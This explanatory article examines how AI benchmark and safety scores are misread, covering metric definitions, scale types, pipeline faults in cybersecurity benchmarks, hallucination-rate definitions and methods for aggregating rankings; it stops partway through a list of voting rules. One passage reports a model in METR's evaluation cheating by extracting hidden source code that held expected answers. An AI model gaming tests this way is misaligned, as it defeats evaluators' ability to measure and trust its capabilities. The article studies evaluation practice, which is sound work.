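# How Aggregate AI Benchmark and Safety Scores Are Misread When the Underlying Metrics Differ

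## What is a headline score, and when can two scores be compared?

Companies that build AI models, and organizations that test and rate them, publish many results and usually put one at the top of the report, such as a value on an index, the percentage of test conversations in which the model broke a rule, or a letter grade. This is the headline score, the one that others repeat. It often comes from a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers, which testers can run on many models. Journalists use headline scores to rank models, and buyers use them to choose between suppliers. The European Union's AI Act also calls for risk assessments that use "appropriate technical tools and benchmarks", as the Oxford Internet Institute's *Study identifies weaknesses in how AI systems are evaluated* (2025) points out.

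### From a property to a headline

Nobody can directly measure a property such as capability, safety or mathematical skill, so testers choose a quantity to stand for it and a rule for measuring that quantity. Then they run the test, combine the results and pick a number to publish. The table shows these steps for an invented result on GSM8K, a real benchmark of grade-school math word problems.

| Link | In the example | What can change here |
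| --- | --- | --- |
| Property | Multi-step mathematical reasoning | What people mean by the words |
| Estimand: the quantity in the world that the number should estimate | The share of all such word problems that the model would solve | The kinds of problem, the conditions, the tools allowed |
| Metric: the rule that turns observations into a number | Count the answers that match the key exactly, then divide by the number of questions | The scoring rule, who or what applies it, the denominator |
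| Measured value | 93% in one run | The prompt, the number of attempts, the length limit, luck |
| Aggregate score: several measurements combined | The average of that 93% and nine other results | Which results go in, and how the compiler rescales and weights them |
| Headline figure | "Model A scores 71" | Which number the publisher picks, which qualifications it drops |

Comparisons can go wrong at the first step, when benchmark designers define the property they want to measure. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 articles that introduced benchmarks for language models. Most of the articles (78.2%) defined the property they set out to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions concerned something contested, such as "harmlessness". Two benchmarks for harmlessness may therefore measure different things. A precise definition alone does not help much.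 Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give the example of a tester who defines bad behaviour as any answer containing the word "hibiscus", which is exact but has nothing to do with safety.

The estimand, the quantity a score is meant to estimate, is what reports most often leave out. *Improving the Validity and Practical Usefulness of AI/ML Evaluations* (2024) brings the idea into AI testing from guidance on clinical trials, where researchers must specify which patients and which effect they mean. Suppose a model gets 80% on a test of 200 questions. *New Report*, a 2026 summary of work on evaluation statistics at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), explains that the 80% could estimate either "benchmark accuracy", performance on those 200 questions only, or "generalized accuracy", performance on the wider universe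 of questions like them. The point estimate may be the same for both, but the margin of error differs, and evaluators may fail to specify which one they are estimating.

A score can depend heavily on the metric, as a case from June 2026 shows. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tried to estimate the "time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A time horizon is roughly the length of software task, measured in hours of skilled human work, at which a model succeeds half the time. The model cheated often, for instance by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR's standard rule counts cheating attempts as failures, which gave an estimate of about 11 hours. Discarding those attempts gave 71 hours, and counting them as successes gave more than 270. The model and the test runs were the same in all three cases, so the treatment of cheating alone changed the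 estimate more than twentyfold. METR does not consider any of the three a robust measurement.

A score also depends on the evaluation setup, meaning everything besides the model that affects it, including the prompt, the tools, the number of attempts, the token limit (a cap on output length), and how a program extracts and grades the answer. If a logic puzzle requires a complicated answer format, a model that solves the puzzle but gets the format wrong will look worse at logic than it is. About a fifth of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed required a structured format for at least some answers.

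A headline figure omits most of this. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) traces the claim that GPT-5 achieves 0.994 on MATH, a family of mathematics benchmarks, to its source. The figure is accuracy on the advanced portion of one benchmark in the family, MATH-500, in the collection of the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The short version is not false, but a reader could easily compare it with someone else's "MATH" score from a different portion.

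### What has to match

Chouldechova and colleagues, who also set out formal conditions for comparing attack success rates, use a medical trial to explain when a difference between two numbers supports a conclusion. Suppose 65% of patients on a new treatment are alive after three years, against 40% on the standard one. The first percentage is higher, but concluding that the new treatment is better means making a claim about future patients, which requires both percentages to estimate the same kind of quantity. If the researchers had counted survivors after two years on the new treatment but after three on the standard one, the comparison would not support that conclusion, however large the trial.

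For AI scores, six things need to match:

- The thing measured. Accuracy on science questions and popularity with users are both "quality" to somebody.
- The population of cases. Ordinary requests from customers are a milder test than requests written to make a model misbehave.
- The denominator, the set of cases out of which a percentage is taken. Ten bad answers are 1% of 1,000 conversations and 20% of the 50 conversations that a filter flagged.
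- The unit and the direction. A rate per message differs from a rate per conversation, and on some scales a high number is bad news.
- The evaluation setup. A model with a calculator and ten attempts has an easier exam than a model with neither.
- The date or version. Benchmarks get revised, and one product name can cover several successive models.

Some differences between scores are easy to correct. A reader can convert units, or recompute a percentage on another denominator if the raw counts are available. Correcting for a different judge (the person, rule or model that decides whether an answer counts as a success) or a different number of attempts is much harder, because no general formula converts one result into the other. Chouldechova and colleagues ran new experiments for their paper because they could not do a reanalysis with the logged data from earlier studies.

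### What each kind of scale permits

Two scores can match on all six points and still not support the arithmetic people do with them. The standard vocabulary comes from the psychologist Stevens (1946), whose *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* classifies scales by which changes to the numbers preserve their meaning.

On an ordinal scale, such as letter grades or leaderboard places, only the order has meaning. Any numbering that keeps the order is equally valid, so a median grade makes sense, but an average depends on the spacing someone chose between grades. If company X has an A and a D, and company Y has a B and a C, three numberings that all keep the order give three different results. With A to D counted as 4, 3, 2 and 1, both companies average 2.5. With 10, 3, 2 and 1, X wins by 5.5 to 2.5. With 4, 3.5, 3 and 0, Y wins by 3.25 to 2.

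Stevens granted such averages "a kind of pragmatic sanction" because they often lead to useful results, but he warned that they err to the extent that the steps are unequal. *Better Assumptions, Stronger Conclusions* (2026) reports that the argument has gone on for most of a century, and sides with the critics. A reasonable test is to try a few other codings. If the order of the companies changes, the ranking came from the coding; otherwise, the average has done little harm.

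An interval scale, such as temperature in Celsius, has equal steps but an arbitrary zero. Differences and averages are legitimate on such a scale, but "twice as much" is not. Going from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius looks like a doubling, but the same change in Fahrenheit is from 50 to 68. Perrier (2025), in *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*, puts ability scores from item response theory in this class. Item response theory is a family of statistical models that estimate the ability of test-takers and the difficulty of questions together. The classification is open to dispute, and *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) reports the objection that any order-preserving transformation of the fitted scores gives an equally valid model. If that is right, a ten-point gain near the top of an ability index equals a ten-point gain lower down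 only because the modeller chose a scale on which it does.

Calling one score twice another makes sense only on a ratio scale, which has a true zero, as energy use and training time do. A violation rate also has a true zero, so 2% is half of 4%. But halving the violation rate on a test does not show that a model is twice as safe, because the test does not define a zero point for safety. Similarly, blind guessing earns about 25% on a multiple-choice test with four options, so a model with 80% accuracy does not know twice as much as one with 40%.

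### Three ways to misread a figure

The most common mistake is probably to compare two organisations' scores when they measure different things. In an invented example, Lab A reports that 2% of harmful requests succeeded and Lab B reports 5%. A newspaper calls A safer, but A's testers tried each request once, while B's tried each request ten times. Each figure may be sound by itself.

A reader can also misinterpret a single aggregate score by assuming that it measures the property it is named after. For example, a hospital might buy the model with the highest "Trust Index" to handle patient records, even though most of the index consists of exam questions. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) cites research from 2024 in which model rankings on many safety benchmarks correlated strongly with a score for general capability. This does not prove that those benchmarks fail to measure safety,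 since more capable models might also be safer, but it leaves unclear whether a high "safety" score reflects safety or general capability. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) calls many benchmarks "largely useless" because they lack evidence that they measure what they should. That seems too strong as a general verdict, since 53.4% of the articles in the review by Bean and colleagues did present some evidence of this kind.

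The remaining misreading is to mistake a change in method for a change in the model when comparing scores over time. For example, a company's violation rate might fall from 8% to 4% in the year it replaces its human judges with a more lenient program. The model's behavior may not have changed at all. To tell whether the model or the method caused the drop, someone would have to test the new model with the old method or the old model with the new method.

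### Noise is a separate problem

None of these mistakes is the same as sampling noise, the luck of which questions went into the test and how the model happened to answer that day. Noise shrinks as data accumulate. In the simplest case, with *n* questions and *k* independent attempts at each, the variance of the average score is

*B*/*n* + *W*/(*nk*)

where *B* is how much the model's true success rate varies from question to question and *W* is how much its answers vary on repeated attempts at the same question. More attempts reduce only the *W* term. To reduce the *B* term a tester needs more questions. For benchmark accuracy *B* drops out, because the questions are fixed, which is why NIST finds that two models can differ significantly on a benchmark without differing significantly on the wider universe of questions behind it.

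With 200 questions, one attempt at each and a score of 80%, the usual 95% margin for generalized accuracy is about 5.5 percentage points either way. With 20,000 questions, it is about half a point. More data narrows this margin but doesn't correct errors in the scoring. If the true violation rate is 8%, the lenient judge, which misses half of all violations, will still produce a rate of about 4% with 20,000 test cases.

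Many benchmark articles also neglect noise. Only 16% of those in the review used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Reuel and colleagues found 181 cases in which more than one organisation had reported the same metric for the same model on the same benchmark, and in 94 of them the scores differed by more than 5%. That threshold ignores sampling variation, so some of the gaps may be due to chance and others to differences in setup, and it can be hard for an outsider to tell which.

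### Who outside assessors are, and what they can see

An outside assessor is anyone who judges an organisation from its published figures without having produced them. Journalists, regulators, buyers and compilers of ratings are in this position for most of what they read, and they usually see little about how a score was produced. In the database that Reuel and colleagues assembled, 96.5% of some 50,000 combinations of model, benchmark and metric lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. On 180 pairs of model and benchmark that both developers and third parties had reported, the developers' entries contained none of the basic settings, while the third parties' entries contained an average of 16.6% of them. Developers may have published some of the missing settings in places the database did not cover. For 98.2% of all pairs of model and benchmark, only one party had reported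 anything, so there was no second figure to check against.

Results for individual questions are scarce too. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which places many benchmarks on a common scale, uses average scores because question-level data are not public for many of the tests. Without those data, an analyst cannot drop faulty questions or rescore the answers with a different judge.

Evaluators under contract with a developer see more information but accept limits on what they publish. METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the text. METR states that the review changed none of its conclusions, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information.

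In November 2026 OpenAI went further and agreed to let four organisations (METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire) work inside the company. According to OpenAI's statement in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, they receive what each evaluation needs from a list that includes saved versions of models, source code, training and evaluation data, and discussions with staff. Under Apollo's terms, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo may publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently, but it may disclose that OpenAI declined. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes a safety researcher, Sydney Von Arx, who objects that none of the four can read the company's internal messages.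 Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) criticises OpenAI for setting different terms for each of them. If one assessor reports a problem and another reports none, the difference may therefore lie in what OpenAI let each of them examine.

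## How can two percentages with the same name measure different things?

Even on a single benchmark, one model can get very different percentages from testers who use different evaluation setups.

Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, measured how different. They audited eight benchmarks of cybersecurity skill, with 48,662 questions in 23 tasks, and ran them on ten models. Two of the models are proprietary, four are general models that anyone can download, and four specialise in cybersecurity. The researchers treat the score of a model *m* as the output of five steps:

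*S*(*m*) = *A*(*E*(*I*(*m*, *P*(*D*))))

From the centre outwards, *D* is the dataset of questions and answer keys, *P* turns each question into a prompt, *I* (inference) runs the model on the prompts, *E* extracts an answer from the model's text and scores it, and *A* aggregates the scored answers into a percentage. Only *I* runs the model, so a change at any other step can alter the score while the model stays the same. The researchers found 15 recurring causes of such changes, which they call failure modes.

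| Step | Failure mode | Largest effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dataset | Nearly all questions are of one type | Over 95% of questions, in five benchmarks |
| Dataset | The answer key is wrong | 238 of 998 suspect questions |
| Prompt | The model copies or trips over a placeholder | 90.9 points |
| Prompt | Instruction and question conflict on how many options to pick | One option picked on 33.0% of multi-answer questions |
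| Prompt | The template does not suit the model's style | 48 points |
| Inference | A stop signal cuts the model off before it answers | 85.9 points |
| Inference | The token limit is too low for the service | 81 points |
| Inference | Paper and code specify different randomness settings | 40 points |
| Extraction and scoring | Two rules extract different answers from one text | 79.7 points |
| Extraction and scoring | Unreadable answers drop out of the denominator | 99.8 points |
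| Extraction and scoring | High is good on one scale and bad on the other | 5 ranks |
| Extraction and scoring | The prompting style changes what the extractor finds | 40 points |
| Aggregation | One method scores probabilities, another scores written answers | 40.9 points |
| Aggregation | Similar tasks give credit by different rules | 70 points |
| Aggregation | Percentages with different denominators sit side by side | 90.5 points |

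These figures are maxima, and several of them concern a single model. Across the affected models, the extraction rule had a median effect of only 1.3 points, and scoring probabilities instead of written answers had a median effect of 2.8 points. The 90.9-point and 48-point figures are weaker evidence than the rest because they compare the affected model with unaffected peers rather than with itself under a repaired setup.

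### Before the model answers

A benchmark can keep its name while its set of questions shrinks or changes. SecBench, one of the eight benchmarks, has 47,910 questions according to its paper, but its developers released 3,000, of which 661 are multiple-choice questions in English. Berriche and colleagues could therefore use only about 1.4% of the questions. When Artificial Analysis dropped questions that had become too easy from its test of factual knowledge, most models' scores fell. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* attributes the fall to the new question set, not to a decline in the models.

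Answer keys can be wrong too. In one audited question, the correct total length of an internet packet with a 20-byte header and 32 bytes of data is 52 bytes, but the key lists 60. The researchers looked for such errors in questions where at least half of the models gave the same supposedly wrong answer, and an automated check confirmed 238 errors among 998 of these questions. That 23.8% error rate applies only to questions that already looked suspicious, not to the benchmarks as a whole.

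The wording of the prompt often matters less than you might expect. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks independently, compared four public programs for running GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 hard science questions. The programs all used different prompts, and some of their default settings for randomness differed too. Epoch AI then tried different prompts and settings with an open-weight OpenAI model and got average scores from 74% to 80%. With so few questions, those differences were not statistically significant.

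But a badly chosen prompt can sharply lower a score. CyberMetric's prompt ends by asking for an answer in the form "ANSWER: X", where X stands for a letter. Google's Gemma-4 copied the placeholder on 404 of 500 questions. Foundation-Sec, a small cybersecurity model, returned nothing on 490 and scored 1.0%, while the median of the unaffected models was 91.9%. Foundation-Sec scored 85.2% under the researchers' standard setup, which removes the placeholder.

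When a model works as an agent, testers also need software, usually called a scaffold or harness, that gives it tools and carries out its commands. Epoch AI found that switching scaffolds changed results on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, by up to 11% for OpenAI's GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese open-weight model. It considers the scaffold the most influential choice in setting up such a test.

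Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, analysed 30,859 agent runs on 22 benchmarks to see which rankings would hold up under new conditions. Their measure runs from 0 to 1 and gives the share of the variation in relative scores that reflects lasting differences. For fixed pairs of model and scaffold it was between 0.935 and 0.994, depending on the benchmark. For models considered apart from their scaffolds, it was between 0.148 and 0.841. More tasks would help little, because with unlimited tasks the reliability of a model ranking approaches

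*V* / (*V* + *U*/*s*)

where *V* is the variance of lasting differences between models, *U* is the variance that comes from some models suiting some scaffolds better, and *s* is the number of scaffolds tested. If *U* equals *V* and there are two scaffolds, reliability cannot exceed 0.67, however many tasks the testers add. The estimates for models are rough, since the nine benchmarks that supplied nearly all the runs had only two or three scaffolds each. Still, someone who reads an agent leaderboard as a ranking of models is relying on the weaker of these two kinds of evidence.

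A benchmark may count a question as solved if the model gets it right on the first try, on at least one of several tries, or on every try. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* specifies first-try scoring for most of the firm's tests, but its data-analysis test, AA-AnalystAgent, requires a model to get a question right on all five attempts. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 62.5% under that rule, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). That is 50 of the 80 questions. The model might have failed the other 30 every time or got them right four times out of five, so its average success rate per attempt could be anywhere from 62.5% to 92.5%. If a rival had a first-try score of 80%, a buyer could not tell from the two scores which model is better.

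Limits on output sometimes produce scores that don't measure the model's ability. SecEval limits answers to five tokens (a token is a word or part of one), but the service the researchers used to run GPT-5.4 rejects any limit below 16, so all 2,189 requests returned error messages. The scoring program searched those messages for the letters A to D, found a few that matched the answer key by chance, and reported a score of 0.3%. With a limit of 16 tokens, GPT-5.4 scored 81.4%. On RedSage-Bench, the released setup ends the output at the first line break, which the open-weight model Qwen3.6 produced before giving any answer. Qwen3.6 scored 0.0% with that rule and 85.9% without it.

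Many current models also have an effort setting, which controls how much they reason before answering. In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led Artificial Analysis' overall index at maximum effort, but one setting lower it only tied with its rivals at 62, as thezvi pointed out in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

### After the model answers

By this stage the model's text is fixed, but its score can still vary with the scoring method. The program that comes with RedSage-Bench calculates three scores from the same answers, and its developers do not say which one counts. Primus-Merged, another small cybersecurity model, tends to give the right letter and then keep writing. It scored 0.3% when the whole text had to match the key and 80.0% when only the beginning had to.

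A tester can also skip the written answer and check which option the model assigns the highest probability. Neither method always gives higher scores. On RedSage-Bench, Gemma-4 scored 45.7% on written answers and 86.6% on probabilities, while Qwen3.6 scored 85.9% on written answers and 59.2% on probabilities.

Two percentages with the same name can also differ in which answers they count as correct. In one CTI-Bench task, a model reads about a cyberattack and names the group behind it. Under the strict scoring rule, Meta's Llama-3.3 got 22 of 50 right (44%). The same released program includes a lenient rule that also credits groups related to the right one, and under that rule the same answers scored 70%.

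Two benchmarks may also score the same skill in opposite directions. CTI-Bench and AthenaBench both test how well a model rates the severity of software vulnerabilities. CTI-Bench reports the average deviation *d* from the official rating, so lower is better. AthenaBench converts the deviation into a percentage, 100 × max(0, 1 − *d*/7.7), so higher is better. Claude Sonnet 4.6 came first on both in the original runs, with 0.80 and 88.6%, but a reader who assumed that higher is always better would put it last on CTI-Bench. The conversion is simple, but the number 7.7 appears only in AthenaBench's configuration file, not in its paper.

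This mismatch cannot fully explain the rank differences of up to five places that Berriche and colleagues attribute to it, because the conversion preserves the order of the models once a reader knows which way each scale runs. In their table of original scores, the model RedSage-Qwen3 is third on CTI-Bench and eighth on AthenaBench even with both lists sorted from best to worst. Other differences, such as the questions and the treatment of unreadable answers, must account for that gap.

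The clearest case in the audit concerns the denominator. In another CTI-Bench task, a model reads the description of a vulnerability and gives the code of the underlying type of weakness. Gemma-4 mostly produced strings of digits or other text with no valid code in it. The extraction program found a code in only 2 of its 1,000 answers, and both were right. With *c* correct answers, *v* readable ones and *n* questions, the two possible scores are

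*c*/*v* = 2/2 = 100% and *c*/*n* = 2/1,000 = 0.2%

CTI-Bench's released rule scores only the readable answers, which makes Gemma-4 look perfect in a run where just 0.2% of its answers were readable. Dividing by all the questions instead describes that run fairly, but the result is far too low as an estimate of the model's skill, since Gemma-4 scored 70.9% under the standard setup. A reader who knew the share of readable answers would have distrusted both scores.

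Testers also differ in how they count technical faults. Artificial Analysis retries a failed request up to 30 times and withholds results affected by persistent failures. When Epoch AI compared companies that host open-weight models, it allowed three retries and then counted the question as wrong. It does not use this rule for its regular published scores. An unreliable server could therefore cause a delay, a missing result or a lower score, depending on the tester.

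### What the standard setup did to the rankings

Berriche and colleagues then ran all ten models under one standard setup, without changing the questions or answer keys. Nine of the ten moved at least three places in the rankings on at least one benchmark. The correlation between the old and new rankings would be 1 if the orders were identical, around 0 if they were unrelated and −1 if they were exactly reversed. It was −0.47 on MMLU-CS, 0.03 on SecEval and between 0.42 and 0.73 on the other six benchmarks. On MMLU-CS, all four cybersecurity models fell by three to seven places.

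The chance selection of test questions does not explain these shifts. The researchers redrew the questions at random 5,000 times, and every shift of three places or more kept its direction in at least 97.7% of the draws. But they did not measure how much scores vary when a model answers the same questions again.

GPT-5.4 was the only model that did not move three places anywhere, but this depends on how one treats the error messages on SecEval. The published rank shifts match the published scores only if GPT-5.4 starts from its repaired score of 81.4%. If it started from 0.3%, it would have moved from last place to first.

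Much of the movement in rank comes from fixing faults. Gemma-4 produced few readable answers in several of the original setups, and it rose three to seven places on all eight benchmarks. The models it overtook each lost a place, though they may have had no problems of their own. The two proprietary models kept their ranks on five of the eight benchmarks. The audit is therefore stronger evidence about small and open-weight models in badly specified tests than about the leading commercial models.

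The "original" rankings are also partly reconstructions, because the benchmarks' documentation left 36 of 72 settings undefined and contradicted the released code on 8 more. For SecBench, the researchers had to supply the prompt, the inference settings and the scoring program.

They also list four choices in the standard setup that others could reasonably have made differently. They let a language model extract the answers, counted unreadable answers as wrong, gave no credit for related hacker groups, and scored written answers instead of probabilities. The language model that judged the answers, GPT-5.4, was also one of the ten being tested, which looks like a conflict of interest. But Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejudged the other nine models' answers and gave the same verdict 99.6% of the time.

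All of this evidence comes from cybersecurity, where answers often have a fixed format that makes faults easy to spot. The researchers did not test whether the same faults are as common in other fields. The broader review by Bean and colleagues does not answer that question, because it examined what benchmarks measure, not whether their programs run properly.

### A lower hallucination rate with more wrong answers

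A metric can also mislead when everything runs as intended. Artificial Analysis reports a "hallucination rate" for its factual knowledge test, and many readers would take that to be the share of a model's answers that are false. The firm in fact divides the wrong answers by all responses that were not correct, including those in which the model declined to answer. Take two invented models that each face 100 questions:

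| | Model A | Model B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right | 80 | 40 |
| Wrong | 12 | 18 |
| Declined | 8 | 42 |
| Hallucination rate | 12/20 = 60% | 18/60 = 30% |
| Wrong, out of all questions | 12% | 18% |
| Wrong, out of answers given | 12/92 = 13% | 18/58 = 31% |

Model B has half model A's hallucination rate but gives 50% more wrong answers. Learning more can even raise a model's rate. If model A learned the eight facts it had declined to state, it would have 88 right answers and still have 12 wrong, but its rate would rise from 60% to 100%.

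When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the test, it argued that scoring rewards guessing unless it penalises wrong answers. The hallucination rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give a correct one, which is useful to a developer training it to say when it can't answer. A user who wants to know how many falsehoods to expect needs the share of all questions answered wrongly, which is the hallucination rate multiplied by the share of questions the model did not get right.

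In November 2025, The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported a hallucination rate of 88% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro and 81% for GPT-5.1. The rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model didn't answer correctly. Gemini answered 53% of the questions correctly and GPT-5.1 only 39%, so Gemini gave fewer wrong answers overall, about 41 per 100 questions compared with about 49 for GPT-5.1. The article explained the rate as the share of false responses "among all incorrect attempts", which taken literally would always be 100%.

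In autumn 2026, Gemini 4 Argon (4%), Gemini 4 Carbon (11%) and Command A+ (14%) had the lowest hallucination rates on the revised test. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%. Artificial Analysis also publishes a net score, which rewards right answers, penalises wrong ones and ignores refusals. Carbon led with 54, and Fable 5.1 had 46. If the net score is simply right minus wrong per 100 questions, Fable 5.1 gave about 22 wrong answers, so its hallucination rate is roughly 69% (22 of the 32 questions it didn't get right). Carbon gave about 59 right answers and 5 wrong ones, so it does better than Fable 5.1 on both the rate and the number of wrong answers. Argon's 4% is less impressive than it looks, because it missed the top three on net score and so, at that rate, must have answered fewer than half of the questions correctly.

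### Developers' scores and independent runs

Developers choose the setup for the scores they announce, so a score can differ widely from what others would get on the same benchmark. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch page for the model it released in September 2026, reports a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle environments. According to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, that result depended on a special harness that rival developers cannot use. The model scored 62.7% with the benchmark's standard harness.

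This model scored 99.9% with software made for it, but 62.7% is the score to compare with rivals that used the standard harness. A common harness tests every model the same way, but it can lack features that a model needs to perform well. Epoch AI notes that MiniMax, a Chinese developer, reported a 23-point difference on a customer-service benchmark between its own programming interface and the generic one.

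Announcements can also compare scores from different sets of tasks. In November 2026 OpenAI said that GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten Claude Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work. Astra's score covered all 122 tasks, but Fable's covered 113 because the leaderboard had excluded nine that involved a fallback model. The two models also ran at different effort settings. IBTimes UK reported the claimed win in its headline and these details in the body of the article.

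If Fable 5.2 averaged 50% on the 113 tasks, full marks on the other nine would have raised its score by 3.7 points, and zero on all nine would have lowered it by the same amount. Full marks on the nine could close a 5.5-point gap only if Fable scored below about 25% on the 113. The missing tasks make the size of Astra's lead uncertain but probably did not create it. In 2025 OpenAI likewise ran its o3 and o4-mini models on only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, which Epoch AI attributes to infrastructure challenges. If a model solved 70% of the 477, its score on all 500 would be between 66.8% and 71.4%.

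Epoch AI found that the scores developers report on GPQA-Diamond match those from independent runs, even though hardly any two testers run it in the same way. This counts against the idea that developers routinely inflate their results, but it is only one benchmark and not a very sensitive check, since Epoch AI saw scores vary by about six points even when it repeated its own procedure. GPQA-Diamond consists of short questions with four options and no tools, so developers have little to tune. They can tune much more on agent benchmarks, so a developer's score on one needs its harness and effort setting stated beside it before anyone compares it with a rival's.

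## What happens to a ranking when unlike scores are averaged?

Even when every test is sound, the method used to combine the scores into one ranking can decide which model comes first. In an invented example, task 1 is scored from 0 to 100 and task 2 from 0 to 10. Model A gets 90 and 6, model B gets 80 and 7.5, and model C gets 75 and 3. A is the best at task 1, B is the best at task 2, and C is the worst at both.

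The simplest aggregate is the mean of the raw scores, which puts A first with 48, ahead of B with 43.75. But task 2 hardly affects this ranking, since even a perfect 10 on it would raise B's mean only to 45. An obvious fix is to divide each score by the highest possible score on its task before averaging. B then leads with 0.775 to A's 0.75.

The table adds the other common methods. Model D, which appears in two rows, is a weak model with scores of 10 and 5.

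| Method | A | B | C | First | Worth of a task 1 point, in task 2 points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Raw mean | 48 | 43.75 | 39 | A | 1 |
| Divide by the highest possible score | 0.75 | 0.775 | 0.525 | B | 0.1 |
| Min-max over A, B and C | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0 | A | 0.3 |
| Min-max over A, B, C and D | 0.83 | 0.94 | 0.41 | B | 0.056 |
| Improvement over C | 60% | 78% | 0% | B | 0.04 |
| Improvement over D | 410% | 375% | 305% | A | 0.5 |
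| Geometric mean | 23.2 | 24.5 | 15.0 | B | not fixed |
| Mean rank among A, B and C | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 | tie | not fixed |

The last column explains the first six results. A leads B by 10 points on task 1 and trails by 1.5 points on task 2, so A wins whenever a task 1 point is worth more than 0.15 task 2 points. Every method of rescaling sets this exchange rate, usually without anyone stating it. Statistical indices of general capability estimate it from data, and people who rate hospitals or corporate sustainability choose it when they set weights.

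C never comes first, because it loses to A and B on both tasks. The choice of method matters only where the tasks disagree.

### Scales that depend on who is in the table

Min-max normalisation gives the best model on each task a 1 and the worst a 0:

(score − lowest score) / (highest score − lowest score)

*TML-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for data science agents, uses this formula because its tasks are scored on different scales, and for some tasks a lower score is better. It first reverses the sign of those scores.

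The formula gives the gap between the best and worst models equal weight on every task. If all the models are within one point of each other on one task, that point, which may be mostly noise, counts as much as a 50-point gap on another. In the example, only 15 points separate A from C on task 1, so A's 10-point lead over B becomes 0.67 on the new scale. Adding D, which scores 10, widens the range to 80 points and shrinks A's lead to 0.125. B now beats A by 0.94 to 0.83, even though neither model has changed and D comes last with 0.22.

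Whoever compiles a ranking can prevent this by fixing the ends of the scale. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a method that uses a lower reference score, which the developer wants to meet or exceed, and an upper one from a stronger model, which serves as a target. The method does not clip scores that fall outside this range. If the scale had been fixed at the first three models' lowest and highest scores, D would have received −4.33 on task 1, and A and B would have kept their 0.83 and 0.67. The references still determine how much a point on each task adds to the average, so aggregates are directly comparable only if they use the same references, as the report cautions.

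### Improvement over a baseline

Another method measures how far each model improves on a baseline:

(score − baseline) / baseline

If lower is better, the numerator is the baseline minus the score. This method gives the most weight to tasks on which the baseline did badly. Using C as the baseline favours B because C is relatively weak at task 2, and using D favours A because D is weak at task 1.

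*1GC-7RC* (Kampa, Deuser and colleagues, 2026) used the formula to rank seven coding agents on seven machine-learning tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 came first with an average improvement of 30.2%. Its gains ranged from 2% on forecasting to 101% on image classification, which supplied nearly half of the total. The baseline program for image classification got only 34% of the images right. The baseline for text classification already got 79% right, so even a perfect agent could have improved on it by only 26%.

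The ranking also depends on whether one counts successes or failures. Claude Sonnet 4.6 came second with 29.3% and GPT 5.5 third with 28.7%. If we count the reduction in errors instead of the gain in right answers on the three of seven tasks that report accuracy, GPT 5.5 passes Sonnet, 38.7% to 37.8%, with the same answers. On mean rank, GPT 5.5 ties with Opus 4.7 for first place and Sonnet drops to fourth. The gaps between these agents are small compared with the variation between repeated runs, so I wouldn't trust any of these orders very far.

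### Multiplying instead of adding

The geometric mean of two task scores is the square root of their product, so A gets √(90 × 6) = 23.2 and B gets √(80 × 7.5) = 24.5. Rescoring task 2 out of 1,000 would raise every model's result by the same factor and leave the order unchanged. For the same reason, the choice of baseline no longer affects the order.

This method treats equal percentage leads as equally valuable. A's score on task 1 is 12.5% higher than B's, and B's score on task 2 is 25% higher than A's, so B wins. But percentage leads are meaningful only on a scale with a true zero. If task 1 consists of yes-or-no questions, on which guessing earns 50 points, and the compiler subtracts those points before averaging, A leads by 15.5 to 15.0. A zero on any one task also makes a model's overall score zero, however well it did on the others.

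### Ranks and votes

A compiler can avoid setting exchange rates between points on different tasks by using only the order of the models on each task. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) calls such rules ordinal and those that also use the size of the differences cardinal. The simplest ordinal rule averages each model's ranks. Models A and B each place first on one task and second on the other, so they tie at 1.5. They would tie whether A's lead on task 1 were 1 point or 50.

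Ranks are a convenient way to combine scores measured in unrelated units. In *Quo Vadis, Visual In-Context Learning?*, Halady, Wei and colleagues (2026) ranked six image models on 12 tasks, using measures that include the overlap between image regions, errors in estimated distance and perceptual similarity. But a model can rank first and still perform poorly. On one set of indoor scenes, the top model's error in estimating distance was 1.48, compared with 1.60 for copying the example answer, and the researchers concluded that no model could solve the task coherently.

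Averaging ranks gives the same order as the Borda count, a voting rule in which each voter awards points by place. Here the tasks are the voters and the models are the candidates. Other voting rules carry over too:

- Plurality counts first places only, so a model that comes second on every task gets nothing.
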